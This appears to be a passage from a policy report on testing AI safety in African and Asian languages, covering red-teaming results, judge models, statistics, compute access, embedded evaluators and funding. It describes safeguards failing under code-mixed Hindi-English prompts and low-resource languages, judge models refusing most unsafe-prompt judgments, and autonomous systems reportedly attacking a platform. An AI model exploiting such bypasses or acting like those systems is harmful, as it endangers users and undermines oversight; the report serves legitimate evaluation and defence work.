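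*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, describes the same effect in Yoruba, which most of the models it tested understood poorly. A company may improve a model's Yoruba without improving its safety training, and a model that had appeared safe would then give more harmful answers. Testers can guard against this by including harmless prompts and by scoring language quality separately from safety.

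Scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most teams use a second language model as a judge, which can hide failures. In one part of the institutes' test, human annotators found 81 unacceptable answers among one model's 400 answers in Japanese. The automatic judge caught 41 of them, which would have put the failure rate at about 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, it missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers. Across languages, the judge most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information. Kenya's team found the opposite mistake in Kiswahili, where the judge recorded "no refusal" for an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi", meaning "Sorry, I can't".

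A newer problem is that the strongest models may refuse to judge. Azime and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed to complete 71% of judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 36%, compared with 5% in English. A team that dropped the missing judgments would lose far more of its evidence in Hausa than in English. Azime and colleagues instead chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.1%. They had people check samples of its judgments in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, and these reviewers agreed with at least 87% of its labels in each language.

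Models can also answer the same prompt differently on different days. Most of the institutes' results come from a single run, but Vij and colleagues recommend several.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a model answers harmfully on 12 of 300 English prompts (4%) and on 42 of 300 in another language (14%). The gap is 10 percentage points, but a different 300 prompts would give a slightly different gap. If the two sets are independent samples, the standard error of the gap is the square root of (0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 300) + (0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 300), or about 2.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 5.5 to 14.5 points, so the model almost certainly does worse in the other language.

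With 50 prompts per language and the same rates, the team would see 2 harmful answers in English and 7 in the other language. The interval now runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the true gap could be zero or twice what the team measured. A team needs about 130 prompts per language for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

This calculation is not quite right if each prompt appears in both languages. A prompt that is hard to refuse in English is probably hard to refuse in Hausa too, so the samples are not independent. A paired test such as McNemar's is then more suitable, because it uses only the prompts that gave different results in the two languages. If 8 of the 12 prompts that failed in English also failed in the other language, then 4 failed only in English and 34 only in the other language. If language made no difference, those 38 would split roughly evenly. The interval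 for the gap narrows to about 6 to 14 points.

With 50 prompts, comparing the two languages prompt by prompt is still inconclusive. Even if both English failures recurred in the other language, only five prompts would have different results, and all five would fail only in the other language. If language had no effect, five differences would all go the same way about 6% of the time, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

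*Inspect India Evals* used even fewer prompts in its pilot multilingual safety test, with only five per model. All five models refused every harmful request, for a score of 100%, but five refusals out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 52%. Five prompts also provide little evidence about each of the languages covered, which were four Indian languages and English. The paper calls its numbers indicative and recommends at least 50 prompts per task. Fifty prompts would be enough to identify a very bad model but could easily miss a gap of 10 points, as the example above shows.

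A large number of test prompts can also mislead. Azime and colleagues have about 1,000 per language, but these come from about 250 scenarios with four prompts each. Prompts about the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the full set provides less information than 1,000 unrelated prompts would.

### Publishing the results

A useful publication gives failure rates for each language, because an average across ten languages can hide one in which the model fails badly. It also gives the number of prompts behind each rate, the model versions and settings, the test dates and the agreement between annotators. It should leave out the exact wording that got past a safeguard, which only the company needs.

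*AfriGuard*, *IndicSafe* and *UbuntuGuard* are among several projects that have put their test data online. This lets others repeat the work, but it also lets companies train models on the prompts. A better score may then show only that the model was trained on the test. A group can publish part of its test set and keep the rest private for later checks.

The speed of publication also matters. The institutes finished testing around February 2025, but the version of their report by Vij and colleagues dates from January 2026. By then, the companies could reply that the models tested were out of date.

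### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The gap between languages seems to have narrowed a lot in the strongest models, but it has not in small ones. The older results come mainly from two large studies. In the first, the safety institutes worked in stages towards testing safeguards. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a pilot in late 2024 in which the United States, Britain and Singapore tested one model, partly in fourteen languages. The multilingual part measured the model's capabilities, not its safety.

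The second exercise did measure safety. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and Kenya was the only African participant. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old, and had people check the answers. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English.

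Safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to bypass them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of those prompts. The two models differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili, so a Kenyan ministry could have reduced its risk by choosing the better one. English was not the safest language on privacy, where it scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Korea AISI, the South Korean safety institute, lists subjective scoring, imperfect translation and the limits of automatic judges among the exercise's results, so small differences between languages deserve little weight.

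The second large study, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, covered ten models from roughly the same period. In its best-known result, the same prompt received the same safety label in all 12 South Asian languages only 12.8% of the time. Requiring all 12 labels to match is a very strict standard. Even if the answer in each language had an independent 85% chance of receiving its usual label, all 12 would match only about 14% of the time. A change from a safe answer to a polite refusal also counted as a disagreement, although both are harmless. The automatic judge, GPT-4o, agreed only moderately well with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.64), which would produce some disagreements by itself.

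The share of unsafe answers varied widely between models. Across all 12 languages, 49.5% of answers from Qwen 1.5 and 20.7% from GPT-4o Mini were judged unsafe, compared with 2.6% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 1% from Grok-3.

The newest figures come from Azime and colleagues in October 2026. They scored answers to harmful and harmless prompts from 0 to 100 on safety and on language quality. The African figures below are averages over ten languages.

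| Model | Safety in English | Safety in African languages | Language quality in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 79.6 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

The safety gap for GPT-5.6 Luna has shrunk to about two points, but its shortfall from a perfect score is still almost three times as large in the African languages as in English (3.3 points against 1.2), which could matter when millions of people use it. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same company and may score Luna's style more favourably. The gap is still very large for small open-weight models. Qwen3.5 4B, though recent, loses 42 points, so age alone does not explain the problem.

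A model also loses points for refusing harmless requests or answering incoherently, so the score of 32.2 for Llama 3.1 8B does not mean that two-thirds of its answers were dangerous. The score is still low enough that a clinic in Kano should not build a Hausa chatbot on that model without a great deal of extra work. Small models matter because they are cheap and run on modest equipment, which is often all that a clinic or local start-up has.

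Most of the study's unsafe prompts are direct requests, so it does not settle how well the best models resist determined attempts to get around their safeguards. The Global South Network presented its planned safety report in Geneva in July 2026, at a session summarised in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). It said models are significantly easier to manipulate in low-resource languages, exposing billions of people to harm. The institutes' test supports the claim about manipulation for older models. Anyone repeating that claim about current models should name the model and the language.

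Local test data can also help make open-weight models safer. Azime and colleagues trained AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a small model adapted to African languages, on examples of requests and suitable answers. Its safety score in those languages rose from 50.5 to 73.9, but its score for cultural understanding fell from 58.2 to 47.8. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that takes fewer resources and adjusts only about 3% of a model's parameters. It improved safety in all ten languages they tried. A university that cannot persuade a company to change its flagship model could still use such methods to make a local health chatbot safer.

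### Why not leave it to the companies?

The companies have the models, money and engineers to do much of this themselves, and they can test a model before anyone else sees it. Their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and speech that mixes languages. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some companies already pay for such work. Google led the project that collected the questions from 155 African professionals, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri work for Oracle, an American software company.

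The scale of the work is another argument for leaving it to them. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said at the network's launch that her company would want careful, community-led evaluations for thousands of languages and probably millions of cultural settings. She added that testers need to repeat the evaluations because a model's behaviour can change after release. A university team with a two-year grant cannot promise to run that many evaluations or to keep repeating them.

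Local knowledge is only a partial reply, since a company can hire a Malawian midwife as easily as a charity can. Companies' incentives and their control over their own tests are a better reply. Amir Banifatemi, who holds a similar post at Cognizant, told the same audience that there is "no penalty of not being safe", and that companies will not give safety enough attention while it is missing from their financial planning. Safety work in a language with few paying customers is an obvious place to save money. A company that tests itself also chooses which harms to look for and whether to publish a bad result.

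Outside researchers have conflicts of interest too. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, helped pay for *AfriGuard*, which tests Google's models, but the team still published middling scores for them. Companies should run multilingual tests on every version before release, as some have begun to promise. They can repeat Sibande's test many times, but they need someone to tell them what the woman in it would say. Independent researchers should therefore write some of the questions, keep some of them secret, and check the published results against their own.

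## Getting access to models and computing power

Researchers who want to check a company's safety results need access to its models, though often less than people assume. The doctors in northern Nigeria can test a chatbot's drug advice through the paid service open to any customer. Finding out why it fails in Hausa is harder because it requires examining the calculations inside the model. Only someone with access to the company's records can find out whether its staff noticed the problem during training.

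| Question | Access needed | Who in the Global South can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give dangerous advice in Hausa? | Ordinary paid access | Most researchers in countries the company serves |
| Would extra training make it safer in Hausa? | Fine-tuning | Customers of companies that sell it, or anyone with suitable chips and an open-weight model |
| Which parts of the model cause the failure? | Downloaded weights | Anyone with suitable chips, for open-weight models only |
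| Did training reward deception, and what do unreleased models do? | Inside access | So far, only evaluators the companies have chosen |

Ordinary paid access is enough for most tests of how a model behaves, which can be run with a short program that sends the prompts and saves the answers. The main obstacles are that the company may not accept the tester's payment method or serve their country. A tester who sends hundreds of requests about poisons and bombs looks a lot like an attacker, so it is sensible to tell the company beforehand. Otherwise it may close the account during the study.

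Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Some companies sell this as a service. The customer uploads the examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer can test the copy but can't look inside it.

To look inside a model, a researcher needs its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues, two of whom work at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, describe what Indian-led teams have done with model weights. One method they describe for making models safer starts by finding the "attention heads" most responsible for harmful answers in each language. Attention heads are small components that determine how strongly each word affects the processing of the others. Another study found that mixing Hindi and English gets past safeguards because the model's attention moves away from words such as "violence"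 and towards harmless fragments of the sentence. Researchers could not have corrected this from the model's answers alone. The correction recovered about 80% of the safety lost to mixed language.

The size of the model determines what equipment such work needs. Weights usually take up two bytes each, so a model with 4 billion of them, such as Qwen3.5 4B, needs about 8 gigabytes of memory and runs on a good gaming computer. Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 gigabytes, more than a gaming card holds. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces that to about 16 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Retraining all of a model's weights takes several times as much memory as running it, so methods that adjust only 3% of the weights suit a university with one or two chips.

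### What 18,000 answers cost

Suppose a team tests three models on 300 prompts in each of five languages, running each prompt four times. That makes 3 × 300 × 5 × 4 = 18,000 answers. If each exchange uses 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the study uses 18 million tokens.

Companies charge by the million tokens, so the bill is 18 times the average price per million. Prices differ widely between companies, and those below are round numbers for illustration, as is the stipend of $600 a month. A team should replace them with its own figures.

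| Assumed price per million tokens | Bill for the study | Share of one month's stipend |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $18 | 3% |
| $10 | $180 | 30% |
| $50 | $900 | 150% |

The actual cost is likely to be higher. An automatic judge that reads every answer could double it. Many African and Asian languages also need more tokens than English for the same sentence, and models that reason at length before answering can use several times as many. A team short of money should first cut the repeats and run each prompt once, which reduces the total to 4,500 answers and still covers all 300 prompts in every language.

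At most of these prices, paying people to read the answers costs more than the tokens. At one answer a minute, reading the full set takes 300 hours, or nearly two months of work, and costs about $1,125 at the assumed stipend. Having people check one answer in ten would take 30 hours.

A study that has to rent chips costs far more. A team might retrain a mid-sized open-weight model in several ways and compare how safe each version is in Kiswahili. Running eight rented chips day and night for four weeks would take 5,376 chip-hours (8 × 24 × 28). At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $10,752, which is about 18 months of the stipend and about 60 times the $180 bill for testing.

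Researchers with little compute can still test models' behaviour in local languages, analyse companies' safety frameworks, and study the internal workings of small models. Testing drug advice, for example, mainly requires nurses. Repeatedly retraining mid-sized models is difficult without more compute, and training anything close to the frontier is impossible. Many of the experiments on how dangerous behaviour develops during training are also out of reach, because they require training a large model several times. A group in Kampala that wants to run such experiments will need a partner with a large cluster.

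### Do US and Chinese companies control 90% of AI data-centre capacity?

The two digital-rights coalitions told the UN in July that a handful of US and Chinese companies "control over 90% of global AI data centre capacity" (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*). This claim probably comes from Oxford University research, which supports a narrower one.

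Satariano and Mozur reported the research for the New York Times in June 2025, in an article the NZ Herald republished. The Oxford team used the customer websites of nine large cloud companies to record where customers could use AI chips at the end of 2024. The three US companies ran 87 computing hubs, the three Chinese ones 39 and the three European ones six, so American and Chinese firms ran about 95% of the 132 hubs. The article's figure of over 90% covers only data centres that outside organisations use for AI.

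That differs from 90% of capacity, because a hub with a few old chips counts the same as an enormous one. The count also leaves out clusters that companies build for their own use, which include some of the largest. The researchers chose only American, Chinese and European firms, so an Indian or Emirati company could not have appeared. The nine firms account for roughly 70% of the global cloud market, according to *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities. Some of the missing firms, such as Oracle, are American.

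The coalitions may still be right about capacity, because US companies have been building the biggest sites. But the Oxford count does not prove it, and a company could easily point this out. Safer wording would be "about 95% of the AI hubs run by nine large cloud companies". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, keeps the narrower wording, while TechRepublic's *Global Divide* extends the finding to over 90% of all specialised AI data centres.

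### Where the chips are

Counting by location gives a different result from counting by ownership, since 63 of the 87 American-owned hubs were outside the United States. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, reports an earlier census, from October 2023, that counted by location. It covered cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres near a named city. China had 27 regions that offered Nvidia's AI chips, the United States had 22, and all other countries together had 52.

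| Country | Cloud regions | Regions with AI chips | Newest chip on offer (launch year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | H100 (2023) |
| India | 9 | 3 | A100 (2020) |
| Indonesia | 5 | 2 | V100 (2017) |
| Thailand | 3 | 2 | V100 (2017) |
| Mexico | 2 | 2 | V100 (2017) |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | V100 (2017) |
| South Africa | 3 | 1 | V100 (2017) |
| Chile | 2 | 1 | V100 (2017) |
| Argentina, Malaysia, Peru | 1 each | 1 each | V100 (2017) |

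South Africa was the only African country with a cloud region. The researchers called countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips better suited to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with none the "Compute Desert". At the end of 2024, more than 150 countries were still in the "Compute Desert".

These figures are old, and they leave out Google's own AI chips. American firms have since expanded in Asia. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon and Microsoft as having announced or opened cloud regions in Malaysia. The figures also omit the number of chips in each region, which cloud companies treat as highly confidential. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that firms had given the impression they were "almost omnipotent" when in fact some regions could serve only a few customers.

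Governments care where a data centre is because officials can inspect one on their own soil and set rules for what it runs. A researcher who only needs to rent chips may not care where they are, unless the work involves patient records. American and Chinese laws can oblige companies to hand over data even when they hold it abroad.

Supercomputing capacity is distributed more unequally. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful listed machines in June 2025. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1%, though they have 48% of the world's people. These figures understate China's share, because owners decide whether to submit their machines to the list and Chinese owners have mostly stopped doing so. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that placed 32% of the listed machines in China, but two years later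 all countries below high income together had only 14%. Scrapped machines are unlikely to explain the drop. The 1% figure is more useful for judging how much computing power a university in Ghana or Peru could find nearby.

Individual researchers' access is harder to measure. The clearest figure for any region is the Brookings finding, quoted earlier, that 95% of African AI practitioners rely on ordinary laptops or limited free cloud services. Most of the other evidence comes from individual cases. The NZ Herald article describes Nicolás Wolovick, a professor at the National University of Córdoba who runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing hubs from a converted room with ageing chips. His best students regularly leave for the United States or Europe. In Kenya, staff at the start-up Qhala rent chips outside Africa and work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep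 and data moves faster.

### Public schemes, university clusters and free credits

Several governments are trying to provide cheaper compute. India subsidises it and is funding a model proficient in Indian languages. Brazil has pledged $4 billion for AI projects, and African governments have discussed sharing regional hubs. Private companies are also building data centres in Africa. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, planned five for $500 million. It expected these to meet only 10% to 20% of the region's demand, and at least 3,000 start-ups had already expressed interest.

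For safety researchers, the conditions attached to subsidised computing power matter as much as the price. A scheme meant to create national AI companies may favour start-ups training products over universities testing models for faults. Before applying, a team should ask what an hour on one chip costs after the subsidy, whether non-profit groups qualify, how long the wait is, and whether the rules allow tests with dangerous prompts. It should also ask whether it can publish unfavourable results about a model that the same government funded.

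University clusters give researchers more freedom, but they age quickly. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that pace it grows 64-fold in three years, the time Cassava's plans took to mature. Governments would waste money trying to keep up. A modest cluster of older chips can run small open-weight models for years, and local safety work is most needed on those models.

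Cloud companies also give researchers free credits. These are convenient for a first study, but the company can end them at any time. A group that tests Google's models on Google's credits also has a conflict of interest to disclose.

Nearly all these schemes depend on foreign suppliers. Cassava planned to buy Nvidia's chips, and Google is one of its investors. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that "sovereign AI" packages from five American companies increase local control but often rearrange dependence on foreign suppliers. Governments can now choose among more suppliers than before. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, points to growing offers from China, India and the Gulf states, and Segun and colleagues report that Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres. In late 2024 or early 2025, months after President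 Biden hosted Kenya's president at a state dinner, the US government left Kenya off a list of countries with open access to advanced chips. Lacina Koné, head of the intergovernmental body Smart Africa, said that Africa would "strike a deal with whoever can give access to GPUs", meaning AI chips.

### When access disappears

Being able to pay for a model does not guarantee access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

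The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security weaknesses, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). None of these conditions protects foreign researchers from a similar order.

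The interruption was short and Americans lost access too, but it shows how a multilingual study could lose one of its models halfway through. If a company could reliably check its customers' nationality, it could obey another such order by cutting off only foreigners. Teams outside the United States should therefore save every answer as they go, record the exact model version, and include at least one open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

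Staged releases can delay research in the Global South. A company may first offer a new model to selected customers or testers, then open it to others weeks later. This can give defenders time to fix security flaws before attackers get the same tool. But if none of the selected testers reads Bengali, researchers in Dhaka can begin only after the company has made its main release decision. Researchers in countries the company doesn't serve are worse off, since they may never be able to test a product their neighbours use.

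### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest and most privileged form of access is to work as an outside evaluator embedded in an AI company. Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough for three reasons: a model can do damage inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's autonomous systems to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in summer 2026.

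In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

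OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo sent six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the model for good results. Goodfire will study models' internal workings.

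This access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

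The rules on what evaluators can publish are better than the access they get. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

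Neither company names an evaluator that belongs to the Global South Network or is one of the African, Asian and Latin American groups described earlier. Evaluators also work largely in the companies' offices, which for Anthropic are in San Francisco, so an evaluator from Nairobi would need a visa and housing there. The June order would also have cut off a Kenyan evaluator's access at Anthropic, since it covered even the company's foreign staff.

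The topics evaluators study may matter more than where the evaluators are based. OpenAI's four assignments concern deception, subversion, internal workings and monitoring, and none is mainly about languages. Yet some questions about languages can be answered only with inside access, such as how many examples of refusing a dangerous request the training data contained in Hausa, or whether the system that watches for misbehaviour still works when a model reasons in Hindi. Evaluators already working inside the company could investigate both without any new access, if someone persuaded them to. For a small Southern group, supplying METR or Apollo with a few such questions is a more realistic aim for 2027 than placing its own evaluator inside the company.

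### The security case and accredited access

Companies have good reasons to restrict the deepest access to their models. Someone who steals a dangerous model's weights can remove its safeguards, and details of a weakness could help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic cites this risk as a reason to share sensitive information with a few evaluators but not with the public. It also mentions commercially sensitive facts about compute and training, but keeping those secret protects the company's business rather than the public.

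Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A five-person institute in Accra could not afford similar security, and companies would be right to worry about sending it unreleased weights.

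But this argument applies much less to ordinary testing. A team that sends prompts to a model on the company's servers never holds the weights, so a theft from its office would expose only prompts and answers. Companies could safely give such teams early access to a model, permission to send dangerous prompts and higher usage limits.

Accreditation could help companies decide which groups get what access. An independent body would check a group once, and several companies would accept the result. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators are a reasonable start. They include expertise in testing frontier models and independence, such as holding no shares in the company. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says tests should also be repeatable. The criteria should count knowledge of a language or a clinic as expertise too, or the scheme will accredit the same few organisations again.

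The requirements should rise with the risk. A group that only sends prompts might need to prove its identity and store the answers securely. A group working with unreleased models might have to do so in a guarded room with no internet connection. One such room at a university in Chennai or Nairobi could serve many small groups that would otherwise each pay for their own security. Accreditation would not override an export order, so US officials would have to agree in advance to exempt accredited foreigners.

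No such system is close to being in place. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Groups in the Global South should therefore make their case before the rules are written.

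### Open-weight models as a substitute

For many groups, open-weight models are the best alternative to waiting for permission. A downloaded copy stays the same, so another team can repeat a test years later. No company can cut off access to it, and researchers can study every layer. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen family. Banerjee and colleagues report work on Qwen as well as on American and French models.

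Small models are also worth studying for their own sake, since clinics and start-ups in the Global South often rely on them. When researchers study a clinic's chatbot built on Qwen or Gemma, they are examining the model in use rather than a stand-in for a larger one.

Small open-weight models are a poor guide to closed models, however. In the previous section's results, moving from English to African languages lowered the safety score of Qwen3.5 4B by 42 points and that of GPT-5.6 Luna by about two. A researcher who generalised from Qwen alone would greatly overestimate Luna's drop. Larger open-weight models would probably behave more like closed ones, but they need chips that few Southern universities have.

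Researchers cannot learn some facts about a closed system by studying open-weight models. A commercial chatbot usually has filters and hidden instructions around the model, and the languages in which these fail may differ from those in which the model itself fails. Outsiders who pay for access can test the whole product but can't tell which part failed. They also can't see the training data, the company's unpublished tests, the warnings its staff raised or how its unreleased models behave. Even an open-weight model's weights don't reveal most of this, and many developers publish them without the training data or the records of how they made the model. However, a team that finds a failure in an open-weight model such as Qwen can send the same prompts to a closed model for a few dollars and see whether it fails too.

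## Paying for the work and keeping researchers

Paying people to write a few hundred test prompts, read a closed model's answers and stay on until the next model comes out costs far more than sending the prompts. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Grace Chege of the ILINA Program listed the overall lack of funding among the obstacles to AI safety work in Africa. Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly since then, but mostly in places where African researchers have trouble getting it.

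### Who pays

Most of the money comes from a few philanthropies concerned about catastrophic risk. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, whose figures add up to roughly $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million of the 2025 total. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

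A new group in Lagos or Lima cannot apply for much of this funding. Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic mostly look for grantees themselves. Astralis, which funds AI safety work in Asia, takes no unsolicited requests. The OpenAI Foundation, which may give $250 million in 2026, offers no way to apply for AI safety grants. Other funders are more open. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has no geographic focus and aims to reply within 21 days. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a Challenge Fund for research institutions and non-profits in any country, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*.

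Development agencies and health foundations are the other main source, and their grants tend to be larger. The table's examples of smaller grants come from Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Open Philanthropy's grants lists, and AI Safety South Africa's fundraising page on Manifund, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The examples of larger grants come from Ford Foundation's *Core support to Building Trust, Safety and Inclusion in Governance*, *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Klein's *AI Grants for the Global South* (2026), and Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

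| Funder | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | ILINA Program, Nairobi | $369,000 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | AI Safety South Africa, Cape Town | $117,000 | General support |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | AI Safety South Africa | $134,000 | Research on evaluation methods |
| Open Philanthropy | Condor Camp | $652,465 | 2024 summer programme for Brazilian students |
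| Open Philanthropy | AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City | $390,155 | Training |
| Ford Foundation | Institute of Public Finance Kenya | $3 million | Core support, May 2025 to April 2027 |
| IDRC, the UK government, Community Jameel and Google.org, 2025 | Research on which AI tools work, and for whom | Over C$5 million | Focus on Africa and Asia |
| Gates Foundation, Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome, 2026 | Evaluations of AI health tools | $60 million | Locally led |
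| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Health and wellbeing in poorer countries as AI advances | $10–30 million | Applications closed in August |

None of the four largest sums is for studying catastrophic risk. The Ford grant supports a programme on governance and technological change, and two others fund studies of whether AI tools help people. The grants from funders focused on catastrophic risk are all under $1 million, and the two Latin American ones train researchers but don't provide them with anywhere to work.

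Money meant for poorer countries may also go to organisations elsewhere. Arizona State University and the University at Albany, both in the United States, advertised the Coefficient call. Albany's notice, *Co-Efficient Giving*, asked interested staff to get in touch and mentioned a two-year time frame. One of the suggested projects was technical help for emerging economies facing job losses from AI. A professor at Albany could win that grant without hiring anyone in a country such as the Philippines.

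### What share reaches the Global South?

The published data do not allow a reliable figure for the whole field. *Announcing Trace* describes a database of more than 4,500 grants since 2003, totalling $2.8 billion, though some entries are rough estimates. Users can search it by organisation or funder and break it down by cause area, but neither the announcement nor Manifund's notes on the database mention where recipients work.

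The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list allows an estimate of the share of one funder's grants that went to the Global South. It names nearly all the recipients of $34.33 million, all of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The share is the sum of grants to organisations based in the Global South, divided by the total. Some of the money went to other causes, such as biosecurity, so a second estimate can use only the AI funding as the total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns 86% of the round to AI, or about $29.5 million.

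| Recipients counted | Amount | Share of the whole round | Share of the AI part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | $369,000 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| ILINA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub | $705,000 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Those two and the Centre for AI Security and Access | $1,030,000 | 3.0% | 3.5% |

Again, whether to include Singapore depends on how the Global South is defined. The third recipient works on sharing the benefits of AI widely without weakening security, according to *Centre for AI Security and Access*. It addresses the South's concerns but is not clearly local, so it is counted separately. Local bodies therefore received about 1% to 2% of the money, though the true share could be somewhat higher because the list gives no location for several small projects.

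This figure covers one year of giving by one funder, which accounts for about 6% of the money in Manifund's bulletin. Coefficient gives far more, and its share may be lower. Its three grants in the table total about $1.16 million. Even if it had made all three in 2025, they would have been 0.3% of its AI safety giving that year. But the three grants are only examples, so the real share could be several times higher.

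A broader definition of safety would change the answer. If 2% of the $566 million had gone to local bodies, they would have received about $11 million. The health foundations' programme alone is worth more than five times that. The South therefore appears to be gaining ground if tests of clinic chatbots count as AI safety, but to get almost nothing if only work on catastrophes counts.

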